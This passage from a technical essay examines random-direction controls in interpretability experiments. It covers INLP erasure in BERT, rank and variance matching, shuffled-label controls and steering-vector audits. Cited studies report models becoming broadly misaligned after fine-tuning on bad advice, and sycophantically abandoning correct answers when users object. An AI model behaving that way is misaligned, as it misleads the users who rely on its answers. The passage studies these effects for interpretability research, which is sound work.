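The scores in the random column fall roughly as the geometry suggests. BERT loses about 4.5 points when a third of its dimensions are removed at random, but 38 points when three quarters are removed.

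The evidence is strongest for the two part-of-speech properties. Erasing coarse part of speech lowers performance by 32 points, about seven times as much as removing 264 random directions. For fine part of speech, removing random directions is already very destructive, but erasing the property lowers performance by 44 points more. The gap for named entities is smaller, at 9 points, but still clear, since removing random directions lowers performance by only 1.4 points.

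For phrase boundaries, accuracy rose slightly after INLP and fell slightly after the random edit. Elazar and colleagues infer that BERT doesn't need this information at its final layer and that the information even does slight harm there. The evidence for harm is gains of 0.21 and 0.32 points. The choice of random directions can make a difference of this size, and *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) warns that a single random baseline can mislead.

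I would not put much weight on the dependency result either way.

The random edit reduced accuracy to 12.31 per cent, and an edit that leaves BERT with no information still scores 4.67 per cent. INLP therefore could do worse than the random edit by less than 8 points, and it did worse by 5. Elazar and colleagues describe the random accuracy as substantially higher here too, and conclude that dependency information is important for word prediction. The results for the other properties they tested support that kind of conclusion much better.

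The gaps also don't show which properties matter more. Elazar and colleagues decline to rank the properties because each edit erased a different portion of the representation.

### Following the damage round by round

In the masked setting, Elazar and colleagues plotted accuracy after every round of INLP, not just the last, alongside accuracy after removing the same number of random directions. They report a consistent gap between the two curves, with accuracy falling much more steeply under INLP.

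These curves are most useful for properties with many classes. One round for dependency labels removes 41 directions, or about 5 per cent of the space, and removing that many random directions does very little. An early gap is therefore easy to attribute to the particular directions removed. But INLP hasn't finished erasing the property at that point, so the early part of the curve can't show what happens without the property.

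In an appendix, Elazar and colleagues also ran INLP with Hewitt and Liang's nonsense labels. Accuracy fell more slowly than when they erased the real property, but faster than when they removed random directions. They attribute the difference between nonsense-label and random removal to the loss of word identity. Removing directions that a classifier has learned can evidently do more damage than removing random ones, even when the labels have no linguistic meaning. Some of the gap between INLP and the random control may therefore come from losing information about individual words.

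### Which words suffer?

Erasing information can affect some words much more than others, which an average over all words doesn't show. Elazar and colleagues broke down the results of erasing coarse part of speech in the masked setting, where INLP removed 240 directions. Overall accuracy was 56.98 per cent before the edit, 54.55 after random removal and 33.28 after INLP.

| Class of the hidden word | Before the edit (%) | After random removal (%) | After INLP (%) |
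|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | 82.29 | 83.53 | 16.64 |
| Conjunction | 78.01 | 72.94 | 4.28 |
| Particle | 96.40 | 95.71 | 18.74 |
| Adposition | 73.80 | 72.21 | 37.86 |
| Pronoun | 70.29 | 61.93 | 33.23 |
| Verb | 46.72 | 44.85 | 34.99 |
| Adjective | 46.41 | 42.63 | 34.56 |
| Noun | 42.91 | 38.94 | 34.26 |

The difference is clearest for determiners (words such as "the" and "a"). INLP made BERT 66 points worse at predicting them, while the random edit made it slightly better. For nouns, INLP made BERT 8.7 points worse and the random edit made it 4.0 points worse, so any edit of this size would produce nearly half of the apparent effect. Without the random column, a reader would overestimate how much BERT needs part of speech to predict a noun.

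The errors are also consistent with a loss of part-of-speech information. In sentences that Elazar and colleagues inspected, BERT predicted "rotate", "say" and "final" in place of "and", "of" and "a" after INLP. Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, an automatic tagger labelled 200 of BERT's predictions as nouns or verbs before the edit and 3,982 after it. Elazar and colleagues do not report this count for the random edit, but BERT's accuracy on determiners and punctuation was high after that edit, which leaves little room for a similar rise.

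In a further test they erased only the distinction between one class and all the others, using 60 rounds of INLP for each class, which made the edits about the same size and so easier to compare. Overall accuracy fell from 56.98 to 51.04 per cent when the erased class was determiners, to 53.12 for punctuation and to 53.40 for adpositions, but only to 55.79 for nouns and 55.95 for adjectives. The random controls all scored between 56.05 and 56.49.

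Read literally, the decision rule would count all eleven classes as important, since every real edit did worse than the worst random one. But the margin for adjectives is 0.10 points, smaller than the 0.44-point range among the random controls. The result for determiners is 5 points below the lowest control, far outside that range.

### When almost nothing is left

In the masked setting, INLP removed 820 directions to erase dependency labels, although the space has only 768 dimensions. INLP and random removal both left accuracy at 4.67 per cent and the divergence at 7.77. Elazar and colleagues note that the edit removed all the information in this case.

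If a projection removes every dimension, each representation becomes the zero vector, and BERT gives the same answer for every word. Its accuracy is then the share of words for which that answer is correct. This explains why *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) also reports 4.67 per cent accuracy, in both the masked and the non-masked setting, when more than 768 random directions are removed. A tie at this level gives no information about dependency labels, because two edits that both delete everything must do equal damage.

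The count of 820 comes from 20 rounds with 41 classifiers each. Even if the 738 directions from the first 18 rounds were all independent, only 30 dimensions would remain, so the 41 directions from the next round would have to overlap.

An edit's rank, the number of independent directions it removes, determines its size. Suppose a two-class probe in the invented three-number network has one row for nouns, q, and another for verbs, −q. Both rows lie on the same line, so projecting them out removes one of the three dimensions. A control matched by the number of rows would use two random vectors, which would almost certainly span a plane, so projecting them out would remove two dimensions.

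The same thing happens in higher dimensions. A new random vector adds no dimension only if it falls exactly within the span of the earlier ones, and the probability of that is zero as long as there are fewer than d of them. So k random directions remove k dimensions, for any k up to d, while k classifier directions may remove fewer.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured how large this difference can be by computing the rank of a matrix of masked BERT representations before and after INLP. The rank started at 760. Removing 240 directions for coarse part of speech lowered it by 210, removing 738 for dependency labels lowered it by only 425, and removing 900 for fine part of speech lowered it by 440. The edits may have removed up to 8 more dimensions than these drops indicate, because the matrix started 8 short of full rank. A random control with 738 directions therefore deletes 96 per cent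 of the space, while the INLP edit for dependency labels deleted at most 56 per cent.

Matching by count can therefore make the random edit much too severe. When INLP still does more harm, as it did for part of speech in the original experiment, overlapping directions can't explain the result, because overlap reduces the number of dimensions INLP removes. When the random edit does as much harm or more, the reason may be that it removed more dimensions. The experimenter can match the edits by rank instead, by computing the trace of I − P, which equals the number of dimensions INLP removed, and drawing that many random vectors.

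## What makes a random removal a fair comparison?

Matching the rank only ensures that both edits remove the same number of dimensions. The real edit may still do more harm for reasons unrelated to the target property, because it removes more of the signal or acts on directions to which the network is unusually sensitive. A matched control rules out only the rival explanations that depend on what it matches, such as the number of dimensions removed.

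Researchers also use such controls in two experiments besides projection. In steering, they add a vector to the representation instead of removing a direction. In the other, they switch off latents of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a representation as a sum of many learned features (the latents), only a few of which are active at a time.

| What the random edit matches | Explanation it excludes | Explanation it leaves open |
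|---|---|---|
| Number of directions, or rank | Losing that many dimensions does the harm | The real directions hold more of the variance |
| Length of the added vector | Adding any vector of that length has the effect | The network is more sensitive in some directions |
| Share of variance removed | Losing that much signal does the harm | The edit removed a correlated feature |
| How often and how strongly latents are active | Switching off any equally active latents has the effect | The latents do something other than their supposed job |
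| The construction, with shuffled labels | The procedure finds harmful directions whatever the labels | The labels stand in for a correlated feature |
| KL divergence on unrelated prompts | Any edit that disturbs the output as much has the effect | Many neighbouring directions work nearly as well |

### Equal rank, unequal dose

Suppose a representation has 768 dimensions, in which ten directions hold 5 per cent of the variance each and the other 758 share the remaining half equally. An eraser that removes four of the ten takes away 20 per cent of the variance, whereas removing four random directions takes away 4/768, or about 0.5 per cent, on average. Both edits have rank 4, but the eraser removes about 38 times as much variance.

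A control that removes enough random directions to match the variance removed by the real edit would still be much too mild. It would need 154 directions, and it would take about a fifth of the squared length from every direction, while the real edit removes four directions completely and leaves the rest alone. A loss of that size, spread evenly, hardly worsens BERT's predictions.

A more closely matched control removes four random directions drawn from the span of the ten strong ones. Like the real edit, it has rank 4 and removes 20 per cent of the variance. But by the k/d rule with k = 4 and d = 10, it also removes on average 40 per cent of the squared length along each direction that the eraser removed. If those directions carry the property, the control erases part of the property too, and it tends to erase more the more closely it resembles the real edit.

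The experimenter can at least compare the share of variance that the real edit and each random draw remove. That share is the trace of ΣQQᵀ divided by the trace of Σ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the representations and the columns of Q are an orthonormal basis for the removed subspace. Computing it doesn't require running the network.

Matching the size of a change can change the conclusion of a comparison, as a related study of fine-tuning shows. Fine-tuning usually changes the representations in later layers more than those in earlier ones, possibly just because later layers receive larger updates. In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, Billa (2026) rescaled every update to the same fraction of each layer's weights. When BERT-base was trained on its original objective, rescaling reduced the slope of change with depth only from 0.265 to 0.238, so most of the pattern remained.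 In the small language model Pythia-160m, the slope fell from 0.131 to zero.

### A control matched on rank but not on use

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad advice can make it give harmful answers on unrelated topics, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for the directions behind this effect in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before fine-tuning it. Nadaf ran the same responses through the model twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. The differences between the two sets of representations gave a low-rank "persona" subspace. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while projecting this subspace out on every pass.

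When Nadaf removed the subspace being tested, the share of answers that a judge model rated as coherent but broadly misaligned fell from 27.7 to 0.0 per cent. When Nadaf removed a random subspace of the same rank, at the same layers and in the same way, the share was 27.5 per cent.

The gap is very large, but the random edit may have barely changed the model's representations. They have 5,120 dimensions, so even a random subspace of rank 8 holds only 0.16 per cent of the variance on average. Nadaf acknowledges that the random subspace was not matched to the persona subspace for how much of the representation it carries, and did not run a matched control.

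General damage to the model is a less likely explanation, because its answers became more coherent, with the average rating rising from 85.9 to 96.3 out of 100. The persona subspace also overlaps a direction linked to the model's role as an assistant (the average cosine is 0.565). This overlap is a less likely explanation too, because misalignment stayed at 0.0 per cent when Nadaf removed only the part of the subspace at right angles to that direction. However, the model no longer learned the bad advice itself, and its score on that narrow task fell from 0.902 to zero. Perhaps removing any subspace that the model uses heavily would have had the same effect. A control that removes a different subspace, used equally heavily, would test this.

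The experiment closest to amnesic probing gave a smaller effect. Nadaf let the model finish its training on bad advice and removed the subspace only while it generated answers. This reduced misalignment by 36.0 per cent (95 per cent interval 16.6 to 51.9), while the random edit increased it by 1.6 per cent.

Random controls don't always have near-zero effects. In another experiment, Nadaf prevented fine-tuning from changing the weights along a related set of directions. A measure of the model's preference for misaligned answers fell by 0.541, but it fell by 0.149 when the constraint applied to a random subspace of the same dimension. More than a quarter of the apparent effect therefore didn't depend on which directions were constrained.

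### Shuffled labels and nonsense tasks

Experimenters can build a control that follows the shape of the data without measuring that shape. They randomly reassign the labels among the tokens, run the whole erasure procedure on the shuffled labels, and apply the resulting edit. The difference between the two class means is then only sampling noise, which is largest along the directions in which the representations vary most. In the invented example, a direction found this way removes about 2.4 per cent of the variance on average, compared with 0.13 per cent for a direction drawn uniformly from the whole space and 5 per cent for one of the ten strong directions.

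To run INLP on shuffled labels as a control, the experimenter has to fix the number of rounds in advance. The usual rule stops INLP when the classifier no longer beats the majority class on held-out data, and a classifier trained on shuffled labels doesn't beat it even in the first round.

Elazar and colleagues rejected Hewitt and Liang's control task because erasing its random tags means erasing word identity. Shuffling labels token by token also avoids this problem, because it leaves no consistent link between word and label.

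*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) combines several of these controls. It examines three networks pretrained on electroencephalograms (recordings of the brain's electrical activity) on five clinical tasks, such as detecting seizures or classifying sleep stages. Clinicians have long described these recordings with hand-crafted features, such as the power in a frequency band. For each of 63 such features, an eraser computes the feature's covariance with the network's representation and projects out the directions in which the two vary together.

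The paper compares each erasure with three others:

- a projection onto the complement of a random subspace
- the same eraser with the feature values shuffled among the recordings
- the same eraser with random numbers from a normal distribution in place of the feature

The random control removes as many dimensions as the feature has components. The eraser removes that many or fewer, because its covariance matrix has only one column per component. But the random control probably removes less variance than the eraser. Covariance equals correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, so if two directions correlate equally well with the feature, the eraser gives more weight to the one with the higher variance.

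The two controls that use the eraser itself share this preference, which makes them stricter. But the paper's criterion for whether a network uses a feature includes only the random-subspace control. The feature must be readable from the representation, erasing it must cause a statistically reliable drop in performance, and that drop must be larger, by any margin, than the drop from erasing the random subspace. Of 945 combinations of network, task and feature, 648 met these conditions. The paper reports the shuffled and normally distributed controls separately, so a feature could count among the 648 even if erasing a shuffled version of it reduced performance just as much.

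### Latents that are equally active

For sparse autoencoders, the number of latents removed is a poor measure of an edit's size. Setting a latent to zero changes nothing on tokens where it is already zero, and most latents are zero on nearly all tokens. Removing latents drawn at random from the whole autoencoder would therefore be an easy control to beat.

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, matched their random latents on how often and how strongly they are active. They asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain everyday and mathematical topics while steering it towards something irrelevant, in one case towards body positions when the question was about probability. In 3.8 per cent of 4,877 responses, the model broke off with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right", started again and did better.

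To find latents involved in this behaviour, they compared answers paired with the right questions and answers paired with the wrong ones, and found 26 latents that responded differently to the two. The rate of successful self-correction fell from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent when they set all 26 to zero. It was 4.2 per cent when they set the matched random latents to zero, a rise within the margin of error.

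The fall of one percentage point has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.3 to 1.7 points if all responses are treated as independent. The true uncertainty is larger because the responses come from only 38 prompts. A repetition on 20 new prompts is reassuring, as the rate fell by 30 to 45 per cent from a baseline of 5.0 per cent.

The control makes it unlikely that switching off just any equally active latents would reduce self-correction, but it doesn't show what the 26 latents do. Roughly half are more active when the answer is off topic and the other half when it is on topic, and some look more like markers of a text's coherence. McKenzie and colleagues therefore claim only that removing the set reduces explicit self-correction. A more demanding control would use latents selected by the same procedure for a different contrast, such as formal versus informal answers.

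### A direction that failed validation

For comparison, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, removed a direction that had failed their own test rather than directions drawn at random. They studied why language models abandon correct answers when a user objects. In eight models, they compared exchanges about the same question and averaged the difference between the representations when the model switched to a wrong answer and when it kept the correct one.

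To pass validation, the direction had to separate the two outcomes on questions not used to fit it, with an AUC of at least 0.70. It also had to score more than two standard deviations above the average from 20 runs with shuffled labels. Each run shuffled the labels only within each question, to preserve differences in difficulty between questions.

Qwen2.5-7B passed validation clearly, with a score of 0.778. Removing its direction at every layer reduced the rate of switching to a wrong answer by 4.8 percentage points (95 per cent interval 1.2 to 8.3). Qwen2.5-1.5B failed validation, and removing its direction reduced the rate by 2.1 points (interval from a 5.9-point fall to a 2.1-point rise). In Llama-3.1-8B, which passed narrowly with 0.710, the rate rose by 1.4 points, and the interval again includes zero.

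Aamir and Bin Adil reason that if removing a rejected direction changed behaviour, the edit would be disturbing the model in some generic way. The reasoning is sound, but their comparison of the two Qwen models is weak. The falls of 4.8 and 2.1 points differ by 2.7, with a rough 95 per cent interval, calculated from the published intervals, of −2.6 to 8.0. Only one fall is statistically significant, but the data don't show that the two differ. The rejected direction also comes from a smaller model, which may react differently to any edit. Removing a direction fitted to shuffled labels in Qwen2.5-7B itself would be a closer control.

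### Measuring dose when a vector is added

In steering, the experimenter replaces h with h + cv, where v is a direction and c is a number that sets the strength. Choosing c separately for each random direction lets the experimenter match the size of the interventions precisely, if there is a good way to measure it. The simplest measure is the length of the added vector, but a long vector in one direction may barely affect the network while a short one in another affects it greatly.

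Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, match the disturbance to the output instead. They run the model on neutral prompts that have nothing to do with the behaviour under study, and measure the KL divergence between its word probabilities with and without the added vector. For small edits, this divergence κ is approximately

κ ≈ ½c²vᵀFv,

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the output distribution reacts to a small change in each direction. Suppose vᵀFv is 4 for one direction of length 1 and 0.04 for another. Adding either at strength 0.2 gives divergences of 0.08 and 0.0008, so equal length means a hundredfold difference in dose. To reach a divergence of 0.1, the strengths have to be about 0.22 and 2.2.

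If s is a score for the behaviour, a small edit changes it by about c(v·∇s), where ∇s is the gradient of the score with respect to the representation. Solving the first formula for c and inserting the result gives

Δs ≈ √(2κ) · (v·∇s) / √(vᵀFv).

With κ fixed, directions can differ only in how much they change the behaviour for a given amount of general disturbance, which is what a test of specificity needs to compare.

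Matching on KL divergence doesn't carry over easily to the BERT experiments. A projection has no adjustable strength unless the experimenter removes only part of each direction. When the main task is predicting words, the divergence is also one of the outcomes, so a control matched on it would partly cancel the effect under study. The method works when the behaviour is narrow enough for other prompts to count as unrelated.

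### Three families of random directions

Luo and colleagues tested contrastive activation addition, a common steering method that uses pairs of opposed examples. For each pair i, they computed the difference dᵢ between the representations of the two examples, then averaged these differences to get the steering direction. They used 128 pairs, each contrasting a sycophantic answer with a non-sycophantic one, and steered Qwen3-14B at layer 28. They measured the difference between the scores (logits) that the model gave to two possible answers.

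They compared the real direction with 320 draws from each of three families:

- Isotropic directions come from a normal distribution over the whole space, so every orientation is equally likely.
- PCA directions are random combinations of the eight directions in which the representations vary most. (PCA stands for principal component analysis, the standard method of finding such directions.)
- Sign-randomized directions use the real pairs, but a coin flip for each pair decides whether to reverse its difference before averaging. This is label shuffling for paired data.

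They chose every strength using only the neutral prompts, so that the divergence was between 0.09 and 0.11. The real direction raised the outcome by 4.232.

| Family | 95th percentile of the effect | Draws that did at least as well as the real direction | Standard deviation of the cosine with the real direction | Share of draws with a cosine of at least 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.349 | 0 of 320 | 0.014 | 0 |
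| PCA | 3.841 | 0 of 320 | 0.338 | 7.8 |
| Sign-randomized | 4.115 | 4 of 320 | 0.577 | 25.3 |

Adding random isotropic directions raised the outcome by 1.12 on average, about a quarter of the steering direction's effect. Since v and −v are equally likely draws, any effect proportional to the added vector would average to zero. The average increase presumably comes from disturbing the model at all, and without a control, researchers would have attributed it to the steering direction.

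The isotropic draws are nearly at right angles to the real direction. In this model's 5,120-dimensional representations, their cosines with it have a standard deviation of 1/√5,120, or 0.014. Outperforming these draws therefore shows only that the real direction works better than nearly orthogonal ones, and directions close to it might work just as well.

### Why shuffling can leave the target in place

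A quarter of the sign-randomized directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one, and by symmetry about as many had a cosine below −0.5. Random signs don't remove the alignment. Suppose every pair difference has length 5, with 3 units along the average direction u and 4 units in a sideways direction that varies from pair to pair. The sum of n differences with random signs typically has length 3√n along u and 4√n sideways, for a total of 5√n. Its cosine with u is therefore typically 3/5 in magnitude, however many pairs there are. Without random signs, the parts along u add up to 3n while the sideways parts still grow only as 4√n, so the real direction gets closer to u as pairs are added.

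Luo and colleagues express this in a formula. The standard deviation of the cosine is approximately

A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖),

where rms is the root mean square over all pairs. For their main experiment A was 0.606, close to the measured 0.577. They repeated the calculation for 21 combinations of layer and example set, all from two related series of Qwen models, and the standard deviation was never below 0.440. Computing A needs only the stored representations, so there is little excuse for leaving it out.

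The overlap matters because directions close to the real one have similar effects. Across all 960 draws, those with a cosine near zero produced on average 29 per cent of the real effect, compared with 73 per cent for cosines around 0.30, 85 per cent around 0.49 and 97 per cent around 0.90. The four sign-randomized draws that beat the real direction had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93. The averages mix three families that differ in more than alignment, so they don't establish that alignment caused the pattern. But they suggest that a wide range of directions would have steered this model nearly as well as the real one.

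Luo and colleagues caution against concluding that the sign-randomized test is broken. The test assumes exchangeability, meaning that if the property made no difference, the data would be equally likely with the two examples in any pair swapped. The real direction would then be one of 2¹²⁸ equally likely sign patterns, so the share of patterns that do at least as well is a valid p-value, whatever their cosines with the real direction. But when the real direction fails to stand out from a family that contains many near copies of it, the result is only weak evidence that the direction is nothing special.

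In another part of the audit, adding the exact opposite of the real direction changed the outcome by −3.898, so the effect depends on direction and isn't just disturbance. But Luo and colleagues had decided in advance that the direction must also beat the controls on the questions where it worked worst, as measured by the seventh-lowest of 128 effects, and it failed to do so against all three control families. They note that nobody had checked the sensitivity of this part of the test, and they describe the result as a failure to establish the claim, not as evidence of absence. Directions for continuing English text in French did pass the full test in both models they tried. However, none of the passes survived an analysis that allowed a small departure from exchangeability.

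For erasure, overlap is a problem whether the cosine is positive or negative, because projecting out v and projecting out −v are the same edit. A control direction with cosine c to the real one removes c² of the squared length along it. The cosines for sign-randomized controls built from these pairs have a standard deviation of 0.577 and an average near zero, so these controls would delete about a third of the squared length along the target direction on average, compared with 0.02 per cent for an isotropic direction. The overlap is usually smaller when the labels belong to unpaired tokens, because differences in word meaning and context add variation in many other directions. Still, anyone who uses shuffled labels as a control for erasure should report the cosines alongside the damage.

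### Specific in one model, not in another

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) applied similar controls more widely, to four language models and seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. Raj chose layers and strengths using one set of questions, then tested the resulting 109 interventions on new questions without changing them. The interventions raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average (95 per cent interval 0.105 to 0.144). Three sets of control directions had average effects near zero. One matched the length of the steering vector, one came from shuffled labels, and one matched the KL divergence to within 10 per cent on prompts about the other six behaviours.

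The effects of the shuffled-label directions can average near zero even if every draw has a strong effect, because they would cancel out if half the directions pointed towards the real one and half away from it. The spread of the draws is therefore more informative than their average. Raj also checked how often the real direction exceeded the 97.5th percentile of its controls, but treated this as a description and not as a significance test because there were only 20 draws per family.

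The controls can also lead to opposite conclusions in different models. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) studied function vectors, which researchers build by averaging the output of selected parts of a model while it performs a task. They gave a model examples of a task with the answers mixed up and tested whether adding the function vector restored the correct behaviour. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means as much improvement as copying in the representations of a correct prompt at every remaining layer. All comparison vectors had the same length as the function vector.

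| Added vector | Llama, English to Spanish | Qwen, present to past tense |
|---|---|---|
| The task's own function vector | 0.824 | 0.544 |
| Comparison vectors built from representations | between −0.316 and 0.085, including the random direction | 0.612 to 0.665 |
| Random direction | see above | 0.175 |

In Llama, only the task's own function vector helped. In Qwen, a random direction did much less than the function vector, so the effect would have looked specific if that had been the only control. But all three structured comparisons did at least as well as the function vector. Two of them came from the difference between correct and mixed-up prompts for the same task, so their success isn't very surprising. The third was the function vector of a different task, so it's hard to argue that Qwen responded to anything specific to the past tense.

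The length of the vectors may partly explain the contrast between Llama and Qwen. They were 26 times as long as the typical difference between correct and mixed-up prompts in Llama, and 77 times as long in Qwen. Shih and colleagues tested one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there, so the contrast may not hold in general.

### How many random draws are enough?

Suppose an experimenter compares the real edit with B random ones. The usual p-value is

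p = (1 + number of random edits with at least as large an effect) / (1 + B).

The added 1 counts the real edit as one of the draws. If the real edit were no different from a random one, it would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all B + 1 edits, so its chance of ranking first would be 1/(B + 1). This is also the smallest p-value the test can give.

With several control families, the experimenter also has to correct for testing more than once. Luo and colleagues use Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on, and never lets a corrected value fall below the one before it. For three families, the smallest possible values are these:

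| Random draws per family | Smallest p-value | Smallest value after correction, if the real edit beats every draw in all three families |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.048 | 0.143 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.0297 |
| 320 | 0.0031 | 0.0093 |

Luo and colleagues first ran 100 draws per family with a threshold of 0.01, which no direction could have met with so few draws. Meeting it takes at least 299 draws per family, and they then used 320. In the isotropic and PCA families, no draw exceeded the real effect, and both passed with a corrected p-value of 0.0093. In the sign-randomized family, four draws exceeded it, giving a p-value of 5/321, or 0.0156. The correction left this p-value unchanged because it was the largest of the three, but it was still above the threshold, so the sign-randomized test failed.

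That failure is borderline. Four out of 320 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.3 and 3.2 per cent, so more draws could have put the result on either side of the 0.01 threshold. It would have passed at a threshold of 0.05. Luo and colleagues were right to keep to the rule they had fixed beforehand.

A single random draw is not enough for a fair comparison, because an edit with nothing special about it would beat one random edit half the time. Nadaf's persona experiment has this weakness, since each random arm used only one subspace. Another draw probably wouldn't close the gap between 0.0 and 27.5 per cent, because the gap is large and low-rank random subspaces all remove similarly little of the variance, but this is inferred from geometry rather than measured. Nadaf notes that the published intervals cover variation between prompts, not between draws. Judging more answers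 would reduce only the uncertainty that comes from prompts.

The number of random draws matters more for controls that follow the shape of the data than for isotropic ones. Isotropic edits of the same rank usually have similar effects, as they did in BERT. But sign-randomized directions range from near copies of the real direction to near opposites, so results from only a few draws could depend heavily on which directions were drawn.

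Searching over many places in a network requires an even stricter comparison. Aamir and Bin Adil scanned up to 1,920 attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) for a direction that predicts capitulation. The best of 1,920 scores will look impressive even with meaningless labels, so they shuffled the labels 200 times, recorded the best score over all heads each time, and required a head's score with the real labels to exceed the 95th percentile of those best scores. They also warn against setting thresholds from the mean and standard deviation of a few shuffled runs. Such a threshold had worked for about thirty layers but rejected real signals when they applied it to hundreds of heads, because the scores for individual heads had more extreme values than a normal distribution.

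The same arithmetic applies to an erasure study of 63 features. Multiplying every p-value by 63 and keeping a threshold of 0.05 would require at least 1,259 random edits per feature, each with its own run through the test data. Features whose edits have the same rank and layer can share isotropic draws, which keeps the computation manageable. Shuffled-label controls take more computation because every feature needs its own.

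## Does giving the true information back restore performance?

Even a well-matched random edit can't rule out that INLP did its damage by removing a correlated feature. The selectivity control approaches this problem from the other side, by giving the network the erased property back. At BERT's final layer, Elazar and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Erase the property with INLP, so that each representation h becomes Ph.
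2. Create a vector of 32 random numbers for each value of the property (one for nouns, one for verbs and so on), and attach to each edited representation the vector for the token's gold label. The representation now has 800 numbers instead of 768.
3. Widen the output matrix to match. Each word in the vocabulary already has 768 weights, and it now gets 32 more, which also start out random.
4. Train the label vectors and the output step to predict words, with the rest of BERT frozen, until the training converges.
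5. Compare the accuracy with that of unedited BERT.

If accuracy stays low after the model gets the true labels back, the edit must have removed something that the labels can't supply. If accuracy recovers, losing the property is enough to explain the damage, but Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that the edit may still have removed unrelated information. This could be information that word prediction never needed, or that the output step can partly work out from the labels.

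### What a label can replace

BERT's original output step gives a word the score w·h + b. With labels attached, the score becomes

w′·Ph + u·g + b′,

where g is the vector for the token's gold label, u contains the word's 32 new weights, and w′ and b′ are the retrained versions of w and b. Since h = Ph + QQᵀh, the edit took w·QQᵀh away from the original score, and the new term u·g is supposed to make up for it. But u·g is the same for every token with a given label. It can replace the loss exactly only if QQᵀh, the part that the edit removed, was also the same for all of those tokens.

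In the invented three-number network, the word vector (2, 1, 3) has a component of 2 along the direction q = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and erasure turns it into (0.8, −0.6, 3). If nouns have an average component of 1.8 along q, we can use the label "noun" to add back 1.8q, which gives (1.88, 0.84, 3). The label doesn't provide the remaining 0.2q, which is the difference between this noun and the average noun along q.

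This matters a great deal when an edit removes many directions. The means of k classes differ along at most k − 1 directions, just as two points lie on a line and three lie in a plane. Coarse part of speech has 12 classes, so their means differ along at most 11 directions, but INLP removed 264 from the non-masked representations. If those 264 are independent, then all the classes have the same mean in at least 253 of the removed dimensions, and a fixed bonus for each label restores nothing there. Some of the directions probably overlap, since removing 240 directions lowered the rank of the representations by 198 when Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the experiment. That still leaves well over 150 dimensions that the labels can't replace.

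If accuracy recovers fully, BERT may not have needed the other removed dimensions to predict words, which is what the control is meant to show. It is also possible that BERT did need them, and the retrained output step learned to use the remaining dimensions instead.

### The results for BERT

Before any edit, BERT's accuracy was about 94 per cent in the non-masked setting and about 57 per cent in the masked setting.

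| Property | Non-masked, after erasure (%) | Non-masked, with labels and retraining (%) | Masked, after erasure (%) | Masked, with labels and retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 7.05 | 73.78 | 4.67 | 20.46 |
| Fine part of speech | 12.31 | 92.68 | 6.01 | 59.51 |
| Coarse part of speech | 61.92 | 97.26 | 33.28 | 66.49 |
| Named-entity type | 83.14 | 96.06 | 48.39 | 60.35 |
| Phrase start | 94.21 | 96.96 | 56.89 | 60.97 |
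| Phrase end | 94.32 | 96.93 | 56.19 | 60.80 |

Elazar and colleagues interpret the non-masked results as a success in most cases, and attribute the damage largely to the removal of the specific information rather than to the loss of rank alone. The exception is dependency labels, where they infer that the edit also removed unrelated features coupled with the dependency features, partly because it removed so many directions.

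The length of the vectors may also limit how much performance recovers for properties with many labels. A vector of 32 numbers can represent any pattern of bonuses for 12 labels, but not for 41 or 45. Testing longer vectors would show whether this matters, but I doubt it explains much of a 20-point shortfall.

### The original accuracy is too low a bar

Four of the six non-masked scores are higher than the accuracy of unedited BERT. Erasure can hardly add information, so the extra points must come from the labels, the retraining or both. Elazar and colleagues checked this by attaching labels to the unedited representations and retraining in the same way, which raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points. They report this only in a footnote, without separate figures for each property.

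The right comparison is therefore the unedited model with the same labels and the same retraining, which scores roughly 97 to 98 per cent. Coarse part of speech and phrase boundaries come within about a point of that score, and named entities fall 1 to 2 points short. Fine part of speech falls 4.4 to 5.4 points short. Its 92.68 per cent is also below the original 94.12, so labels and retraining together did not undo the damage. The shortfall for dependency labels grows from about 20 points to about 24.

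The phrase-boundary results suggest that the extra points come from training the output step on the task itself. Erasing the boundaries did no harm in the non-masked setting, yet accuracy rose by 2.6 to 2.8 points once Elazar and colleagues added the labels and retrained. BERT already has the word in its input in this setting, so knowing whether a phrase starts there can't help much in reproducing it, and most of the gain presumably comes from the training.

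In the masked setting, the ceiling must exceed the original accuracy by even more, because the word is hidden and the gold label gives information about it that BERT never had. A probe could read coarse part of speech from the masked representations only 84.4 per cent of the time, while the gold labels are correct by definition. With those labels, the erased model reached 66.49 per cent accuracy, 9.5 points above unedited BERT.

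Elazar and colleagues don't report a masked ceiling, but their other results give a lower bound on it for fine part of speech. A word's fine tag generally determines its coarse tag, so the intact model with fine labels should reach at least about 66.5 per cent. The erased model reached 59.51 per cent, which is above the original 56.98 but at least about 7 points below the ceiling. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues got 66.95 per cent with fine labels after mean projection, a much smaller edit, which supports this estimate. Elazar and colleagues also describe the recovery for fine part of speech as incomplete.

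### Retraining can use what the edit left behind

If an edit deletes everything and the output step has only the labels, it can learn just one answer per label. The best answer is the most common word with that label. If half of all determiners are "the", predicting "the" for every determiner is right half the time. With 41 dependency labels, such a model can predict at most 41 different words.

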